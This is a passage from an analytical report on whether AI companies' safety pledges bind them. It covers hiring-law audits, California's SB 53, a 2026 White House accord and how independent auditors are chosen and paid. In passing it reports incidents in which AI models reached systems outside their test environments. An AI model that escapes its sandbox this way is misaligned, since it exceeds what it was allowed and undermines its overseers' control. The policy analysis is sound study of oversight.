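The roughly 95 percent of employers that posted no audit did not necessarily break the law. Some may have used no such software. Others may have used it and decided that the law didn't apply, since the city's rules cover a tool only if its output replaces human judgement or outweighs every other factor. An employer whose recruiters treat a score as one consideration among several can therefore post nothing. Outsiders can't distinguish these employers from one that ignores the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because a missing audit proves neither compliance nor a breach.

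The same discretion may also skew which audits employers post. Nearly all of those that Wright and colleagues found reported ratios above 0.8. The software may produce results that even, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't cover their software. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, told SHRM, an association for human resources staff, that the law was "absolutely toothless" because it gives employers so much latitude.

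Consumer Reports' *New Research*, by a partner in the study, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits.

A later audit by the New York State Comptroller found the city department's enforcement of the law "ineffective", partly because of poor handling of complaints, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The department had particular trouble spotting breaches when employers disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). It had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible breaches at the same companies, according to AI Audits USA.

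If all 17 were real violations, the department caught about 6 percent of the violations at companies it had checked. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) gives the penalty as $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. With a 6 percent chance of detection, the expected penalty at the top rate is $90 a day, and less for the many employers that nobody reviewed. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so enforcement may improve.

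SB 53 avoids part of this problem. It covers a handful of very large companies, identified by revenue and computing power, so a missing framework is easy to notice. But each company still decides whether its framework's requirements apply to a given model. OpenAI decided that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the independence that would have triggered extra safeguards, much as a New York employer decides that its software isn't covered. An outsider who sees no safeguards therefore can't be sure that any were required.

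### A direct order

The American government showed in June 2026 that it can stop a release without relying on a pledge or a framework. A Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), describes how the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June. The models returned on 1 July.

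This is a much clearer case of constraint than any pledge. Anthropic had been offering the models and withdrew them because of the order, so it would almost certainly have kept offering them otherwise. The department also acted before any court had found a violation, whereas Bonta sued four months after the attack on Hugging Face.

However, a forced withdrawal shows only that the government had power over Anthropic, not that the models were too dangerous to sell or that 19 days made them safer. A company can work out roughly what SB 53 and its own framework require by reading them, but it can't plan around an official's discretion in the same way. Pledges and frameworks at least commit a company to reasons that others can examine.

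### Whether pledges delay law or draft it

Critics say voluntary commitments delay legislation, while supporters say they give legislators something to build on. There is more direct evidence for the supporters' claim. California's legislature cited the companies' frameworks as an existing practice and made it compulsory. New York then amended its act to resemble California's. Rules that Anthropic first wrote for itself in 2023 had therefore shaped the law of two large states within three years.

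The laws share weaknesses with the voluntary frameworks they came from. Developers chose their own thresholds under those frameworks, and they still do under SB 53. A law based on what leading companies already do will mostly constrain companies that do less.

The claim about delay is harder to test, because nobody knows when California would have legislated if companies had promised nothing. SB 53 came about two years after the first framework. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal, in April 2021, to entry into force. That process began before frontier developers were making safety pledges, so legislation can be slow without them. Congress has not passed a comprehensive law more than three years after the White House commitments, although Barmann notes that OpenAI and Anthropic support a pending bill. Pledges may have contributed to that delay, but so may ordinary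 deadlock and the industry's lobbying.

Pledges probably influenced the content of the laws more than their timing. SB 1047 would have required safety testing, but it was vetoed, and the bill enacted later required companies to disclose and follow their own plans. Company frameworks made that milder option available. Without them, legislators might have passed a stricter law or none at all.

OpenAI's later request to strengthen SB 53 suggests that companies still hope to draft the rules. The Next Web reports that OpenAI wants states to adopt compatible protections that eventually become a national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company had already tightened controls on its own training, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier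 research". A legal requirement would impose similar costs on its large rivals. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI controls, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect established developers by burdening smaller ones. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so that worry is premature for California, but it would become serious if legislators lowered the threshold.

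### Whether liability makes companies promise less

Once a company can be punished for breaking its promises, its lawyers have a reason to remove some of them. Suppose a developer considers promising six weeks of outside testing before every release, and expects to miss that target once in ten releases. Under SB 53 each miss could cost $1 million, so the promise carries an expected fine of up to $100,000 per release, plus the embarrassment of a lawsuit. A promise of "appropriate" testing carries almost no expected fine, because a prosecutor could hardly prove a breach. The company might run the same tests under the vaguer promise, but outsiders would know less about them.

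SB 53 does little to prevent this. It requires a developer's framework to cover ten subjects but doesn't require a firm commitment on any of them. Its good-faith exception protects a developer that makes honest misstatements about its compliance, but not one that honestly tries and fails to follow an ambitious rule. A careful developer with a detailed framework may therefore face more legal risk than a careless one with a vague framework.

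Some recent revisions fit this prediction, such as Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause and xAI's removal of its numerical limit on lying. But liability may not have caused either change, since Anthropic had begun softening its promise before California passed the act, and competition could explain both.

Meta's refusal to sign the EU code is better evidence, because Kaplan cited legal uncertainty. Yet most of Meta's American rivals signed the same text, so the risk of liability evidently didn't deter everyone. The reduced scrutiny that came with signing may have outweighed that risk.

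Fewer promises would have some benefits. If companies delete the ones they never meant to keep, those that remain become more informative, and customers stop relying on the rest. The harm comes when a company deletes a promise that it would have kept under pressure. Researchers could look for this by comparing how the specificity of frameworks changed after January 2026 at developers that SB 53 covers and at those too small for its main duties. Zhu's records of individual commitments would be a good place to start, though few small developers publish a framework.

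## Which features make a pledge bind

AI companies have been making pledges for only a few years, which is too short to establish which kinds they will keep when doing so is expensive. Chemical manufacturers and other companies have made similar pledges since the 1980s, and researchers have compared what signatories and non-signatories did afterwards.

### Promises in older industries

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, started in Canada in 1985, shortly after a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The main American trade association adopted it in 1988 and required every member to take part. Members promised to follow a set of principles and six codes of practice on subjects such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. Each company assessed its own progress, and the association did not penalise those that made little.

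Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) tested whether the programme made its members cleaner. They used federal records of toxic emissions from about 3,600 plants between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant with others of its size in the same line of business. Member companies tended to be dirtier to begin with, and they improved more slowly than non-members. Emissions were falling across the industry, so without the comparison to non-members, the association could have cited its members' progress as proof that the programme worked.

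Using data up to 2001, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) reached a less favourable result, estimating that taking part raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent relative to similar plants outside the programme. But in a companion study they found that it reduced the likelihood of accidents by roughly two-thirds. One plausible reason is that explosions harm a company's own workers and equipment, while routine pollution mostly harms other people.

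In 2005 the American association began requiring members to get independent certification instead of relying on their own assessments. The certificate covers a company's system for managing risks, not the amount it emits, so a certified company can still pollute heavily. Members also had to get certified at around the same time, which makes it hard to separate the effect of certification from other changes in the industry.

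ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard open to companies in any industry, provides clearer evidence on outside certification. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities and found that certified ones cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after allowing for each facility's earlier record. They described the standard as having a "weak sword" because it relies on outside audits and has few penalties. Even a weak check may therefore be more effective than self-assessment. But the facilities chose whether to seek certification, and the statistical adjustments may not have removed every difference between the two groups.

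The UN Global Compact, launched in 2000, asks companies to support ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. Daniel Berliner and Aseem Prakash (2015) followed almost 3,000 American companies from 2000 to 2010. Members did worse than non-members on the costly and fundamental parts of their human rights and environmental records, and improved only on more superficial ones. The Compact expels companies that fail to file annual progress reports. But it doesn't check whether a company's conduct has improved, so a company can remain a member by continuing to file them.

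Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) studied when promises to self-regulate are more than symbolic. They looked at American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had told the Environmental Protection Agency that they would police themselves. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to follow through if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of penalties or had a poor record of obeying the law. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement but can't replace it.

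### What carries over to AI

AI developers, like chemical companies, are tempted to free-ride. After Bhopal, the public distrusted the whole chemical industry, so a programme that improved the industry's image helped every company, including those that did nothing. A disaster at one AI developer would likewise hurt the others. However, there are only a handful of leading AI developers, and each has the expertise and the motive to notice when a rival cuts corners. A developer that skips its share of the work is therefore somewhat more likely to get caught than one chemical plant among thousands.

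Researchers could identify the laggards in Responsible Care because a federal law made large plants report their toxic emissions whether or not they had joined. AI developers have no comparable duty to report how long they test or how often their safeguards fail. Chemical plants also pollute every day, whereas the worst AI failures should be rare, so a few years without one are weak evidence that developers are careful. If careful testing halved a developer's yearly chance of a serious accident from 4 percent to 2 percent, a group of six careless developers would have a 29 percent chance of getting through five years without an accident, compared with 55 percent for six careful ones.

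AI pledges in the United States also lack the condition that Short and Toffel found most helpful, because no American agency routinely inspects AI developers as environmental officials inspect factories. Officials in Europe and some U.S. states have gained new powers but have had little time to use them.

### Six features

The older studies and the AI cases together suggest that six features help a promise constrain the company that makes it. The promise names a precise act, outsiders can observe whether the company performs it, and someone with enough access verifies what outsiders can't see. Breaking the promise brings a sanction, rewriting it is difficult, and it still holds if rivals behave badly.

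Precision matters because people have to agree on what counts as a breach. OpenAI never told its Superalignment team how to calculate the promised 20 percent of computing power, so people who felt the team had received too little could not prove it. Even a precise promise may require nothing new. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency invited companies to help halve emissions of 17 chemicals from their 1988 level by 1995. Emissions reached that target a year early, but some of the drop had come before the programme began. When Gamper-Rabindran (2006) excluded two chemicals that the law was already phasing out, she found that participants in several key industries had not reduced the harm from their emissions.

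Companies most clearly act on time when outsiders can observe the act. Meta and xAI published their safety documents just as the Seoul deadline arrived, and anyone could see whether they had. New York City's hiring law also required a public document, but employers could decide privately that the law didn't apply to them, so a missing audit didn't prove that an employer had broken the law. Outsiders can more easily tell whether a company has kept a promise if the company must also declare when it thinks an exception applies.

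Most safety work happens where outsiders can't see it, so someone with access has to check it. The best evidence for this is the contrast between self-assessed Responsible Care and audited ISO 14001, though the two programmes differ in other ways. The checker also has to examine whether the safeguards work, because an audit of management procedures would not detect a model that its safeguards fail to control.

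In the earlier model of signing, a heavy enough sanction kept insincere companies from joining. Lenox and Jennifer Nash (2003) found signs of this when they compared four trade associations' environmental programmes. Dirtier companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, while cleaner ones were more likely to join a forestry programme whose association expelled members for breaking its rules. The Global Compact, however, expels companies for failing to file paperwork, and its experience suggests that a sanction mainly produces the specific act it depends on.

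How hard a pledge is to rewrite is the feature with the strongest support in the AI cases. OpenAI removed its ban on military use by editing a web page, and Anthropic replaced its promise to pause after explaining itself at length. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general is harder to change because the state would have to consent. A company could make its own promises similarly hard to change by writing them into contracts with customers or by giving an outside body a vote on revisions.

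The sixth feature involves a trade-off. Anthropic's newer promise to delay lapses when careless rivals are close behind, which may be when a delay is most needed. The company's two limits on military use had no such exception, and it kept them. But unconditional promises are harder to keep, so companies will make fewer of them. They suit actions a company can take no matter what its rivals do, such as publishing test results. For a long pause, a joint promise that every party can verify is more realistic.

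### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 the leading American developers made a new joint promise at the White House, and it has some of these features. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that President Trump and six executives signed the two-page document. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the White House commitments of 2023, did not sign this document.

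Trump published the document as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and it is also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general.

Under the accord, each company should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. The company should also ensure that its models don't hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways.
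2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Only the clause on hacking commits companies to a result. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached systems outside their test environments, and another such incident would be hard to reconcile with the clause. The other provisions require procedures, and a company could satisfy them with a small team, a narrow audit and a committee that meets rarely.

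Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which has the most experience punishing companies for breaking public promises. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

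The promise was also less likely to be followed by legislation than in 2023. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the White House's announcement of the 2023 pledges, said the Biden administration would also develop an executive order and pursue bipartisan legislation. The accord says that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense, but Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation. Short and Toffel found that plants kept their promises better when they had not made them under an explicit threat, so the lack of one could even help, but those plants also had inspectors.

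Commentators on the accord disagree mostly about how much self-regulation can achieve. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves questions unanswered. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Evidence from older industries gives both views some support. ISO 14001, a private standard, seems to have reduced pollution with few penalties, but it had a common text that auditors could apply to every company, and the accord has nothing that detailed.

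### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates until early December, when the companies agreed on some with a White House task force. The table gives the dates reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), which lists Musk's company SpaceX, whereas the September reports list xAI.

| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
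| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company names a team, but not whether anyone listens to it |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company gives it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The announcement and how specific it is |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Very little, unless the company publishes them |
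| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board, which would review compliance | Very little, and a failed attempt would satisfy the wording |

The dates make the accord much easier to check, but the order of the steps is odd. Companies have to hire auditors a month before they need minimum standards for the controls those auditors will examine. The accord also sets no deadline for finishing the audits, so a board committee could hold its January review without an audit report.

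Meeting a deadline won't prove that the accord changed anything, because some of the companies were already moving toward outside evaluation. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models, noted in May that several developers had voluntarily given outside evaluators access before release. Two weeks before the signing, Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reported that OpenAI was backing a bill to require embedded outside evaluators and that Amodei had called for something similar. For OpenAI and Anthropic, hiring an auditor is therefore a fairly shallow commitment in the sense that Downs and colleagues use for treaties, meaning that it requires little they wouldn't have done anyway.

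The companies that had shown less interest in outside testing will be the most informative cases. xAI weakened its promise of outside testing in 2025, and Nvidia mainly sells chips. If either brings in a demanding auditor, the accord will be one of the more likely explanations. However, lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack have also given every developer reasons to want an independent opinion on file.

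### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The rest of the accord depends heavily on the audit, because outsiders can't see the internal controls, the monitoring team or the committee's discussions. The same gap existed in 2023, when O'Brien and Miller reported that some of the White House commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would do the auditing.

Under the December terms, the company hires the auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an article for Fortune, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would gain business from rules requiring accreditation. Her description of the gap is still right, whether or not accreditation is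 the remedy.

A company that picks its own auditor can get a favourable result even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a developer's safeguards are inadequate, and each of five auditors independently has a 20 percent chance of missing the problem. If someone else picks one of the five at random, the developer has a 20 percent chance of a clean report. If the developer can learn all five auditors' views first and hire the one with the most favourable view, its chance rises to 67 percent, because only one of them has to miss the problem.

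A second difficulty is that companies pay their own auditors, so an auditor that delivers bad news may lose the client. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal. In response, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the public companies they audit, made independent directors responsible for hiring auditors, and created a board to inspect audit firms.

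The accord borrows the idea of independent directors but apparently doesn't give them the power to hire the auditor. A company without a suitable committee can meet the December deadline only if its executives choose the auditor. Because that deadline comes first, companies may also be tempted to ask their new auditors to help write the January standards. Desai warns that a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls it reviews.

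Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For about half of 473 plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

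The experiment is the strongest evidence that the choice and payment of auditors matter, though it changed several things at once and can't isolate the effect of any one. It also relied on a numerical limit and on readings that a second team could repeat. AI auditors often have neither, so a lenient judgement about a model's safeguards would be harder to expose than a false reading from a chimney.

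*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors disclose their financial relationships and observe a waiting period before moving between audit work and industry, in either direction. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that Congress created after Enron, could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Several co-authors work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI systems and could gain from a larger market. But the proposed rules would also restrict those organisations, which makes the advice less self-serving than a simple call for more audits.

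Industry leaders have suggested other arrangements. According to Rubio-Licht, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants an American standards body like the one that oversees stockbrokers, and Musk wants leading developers to test one another's models. Rivals have the skill and a reason to look hard for faults, but they also have reason to exaggerate what they find, or to go easy on one another if each expects to be tested in turn. Few companies would want a competitor to see an unreleased model. A standards body that collected fees from every developer and assigned the auditors itself would come closest to the arrangement in Gujarat.

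### What the auditor can see

An independent auditor with poor access can report only what the company chooses to show. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's claims, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". They say this access should cover staff interviews, governance records, training processes and records of how a company divides up its computing power. An auditor with the computing records could have established how much OpenAI's Superalignment team received.

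Brundage and colleagues grade audits by four assurance levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI. They recommend the second, which requires more access to private information and covers risks across the whole company, as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level, for technical and organisational reasons.

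The accord apparently doesn't set a level of audit, so a company could comply with an audit weaker than the best that developers already allow. Industry guidance leaves developers the same choice. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) wrote that developers "may engage" outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results. It also distinguished confirmatory assessments, which examine how a developer ran its tests and whether its conclusions follow, from assessments that apply independent methods. The accord's auditor could do either. A purely confirmatory audit might find that a company followed its test plan but miss a danger that the plan didn't cover.

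*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* argues that evaluators need to examine a model's internal computations to find hidden capabilities, and that developers refuse this access because it might expose trade secrets. It proposes secure hardware that lets evaluators run approved analyses without extracting the model's weights. This could remove the objection for companies that sincerely hold it. If a company still refused once the risk to its secrets was small, that would suggest it had other reasons.

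Amodei has gone further than most by proposing that evaluators get "employee-like access" to check whether developers follow their safety practices and commitments. Evaluators working among the staff could notice a skipped test or a hurried meeting that no document records. They might also come to depend on the company's goodwill, particularly if it can end their access at any time. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight. A good test would be whether evaluators can publish a finding that the company disputes and keep their access afterwards.

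### What gets published and what happens next

Under the accord, the external auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board. Neither Mascellino nor Stan mentions a duty to publish them. If the findings stay private, customers and legislators will know only that the audit took place, though directors may learn a great deal from it.

Publishing a full audit report would sometimes be dangerous, since details of a weak safeguard could help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to executives, the board and in some cases regulators, and publishing a summary or redacted version. The summary would state the audit's scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning. Desai similarly wants reports to state their limits and any significant findings, so that readers don't mistake a narrow test for a general endorsement. A company could publish this information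 without revealing how to get around its safeguards.

An audit can also go out of date quickly, because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them, whereas chemical plants often run the same process for years. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A single audit in early 2027 would reveal little about a model released that summer.

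Even a thorough, public audit doesn't force a company to act on the findings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a requirement to fix the faults the testers find. The accord asks the board committee to ensure that the company fixes problems, but it reportedly sets no deadline and doesn't stop the company from releasing the model in the meantime. Directors who wanted to meet a launch date could therefore accept a plan to fix the fault later.

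Breaking the accord may bring some penalties indirectly. If a developer copied its audit commitment into its safety framework, California could fine it for skipping the audit. A claim that an independent auditor had examined every model would also be specific enough for a prosecutor to prove false. And the companies may not want to disappoint the government whose task force set the deadlines, since it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. That pressure is unreliable, because officials might overlook a missed deadline at a company they favour.

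### Four instruments compared

The table rates four kinds of promise on the six features. The ratings are rough judgements, and adding them up would be a mistake because some features are nearly useless without others, as a sanction is without verification. A principles document gets its one good rating for having no exception for rivals, but it has none because it demands so little that no company needs one.

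| Feature | Typical principles document | White House pledges, 2023 | Safety framework of a large developer | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise act | Weak: names values such as fairness | Mixed: marking AI images is specific, "empowering" safety teams is not | Mixed: names tests and thresholds, but many rules say "may consider" | Mixed: hiring an auditor by a set date is specific, adequate controls are not |
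| Observable performance | Weak: no agreed sign of success | Mixed: outsiders can see published reports but not the security of model weights | Mixed: outsiders can see the text and its revisions but few of the tests | Mixed: outsiders can see a roadmap but not whether the controls work |
| Verification with access | Weak: usually nobody checks | Weak: calls for outside testing, but nobody monitors compliance | Weak to mixed: the company mostly chooses its testers, though some states can investigate | Mixed: requires an outside auditor but doesn't define access or independence |
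| Sanction | Weak: mostly criticism | Weak: no penalty of its own | Mixed: fines in California, small beside a leading developer's revenue | Weak: no announced penalty, only possible indirect ones |
| High cost of rewriting | Weak: the publisher can edit it at will | Mixed: no company can edit the joint text, but each can quietly stop complying | Weak: the company can revise it and explain afterwards | Mixed: a joint text with the president's backing, but informal dates that officials could move |
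| Independence from rivals | Strong on paper: no exceptions, but few demands | Fairly strong: no general exception for rivals' conduct | Weak at Anthropic and OpenAI: both make allowance for careless rivals | Fairly strong: no reported exception for rivals, and six competitors made the same promise |
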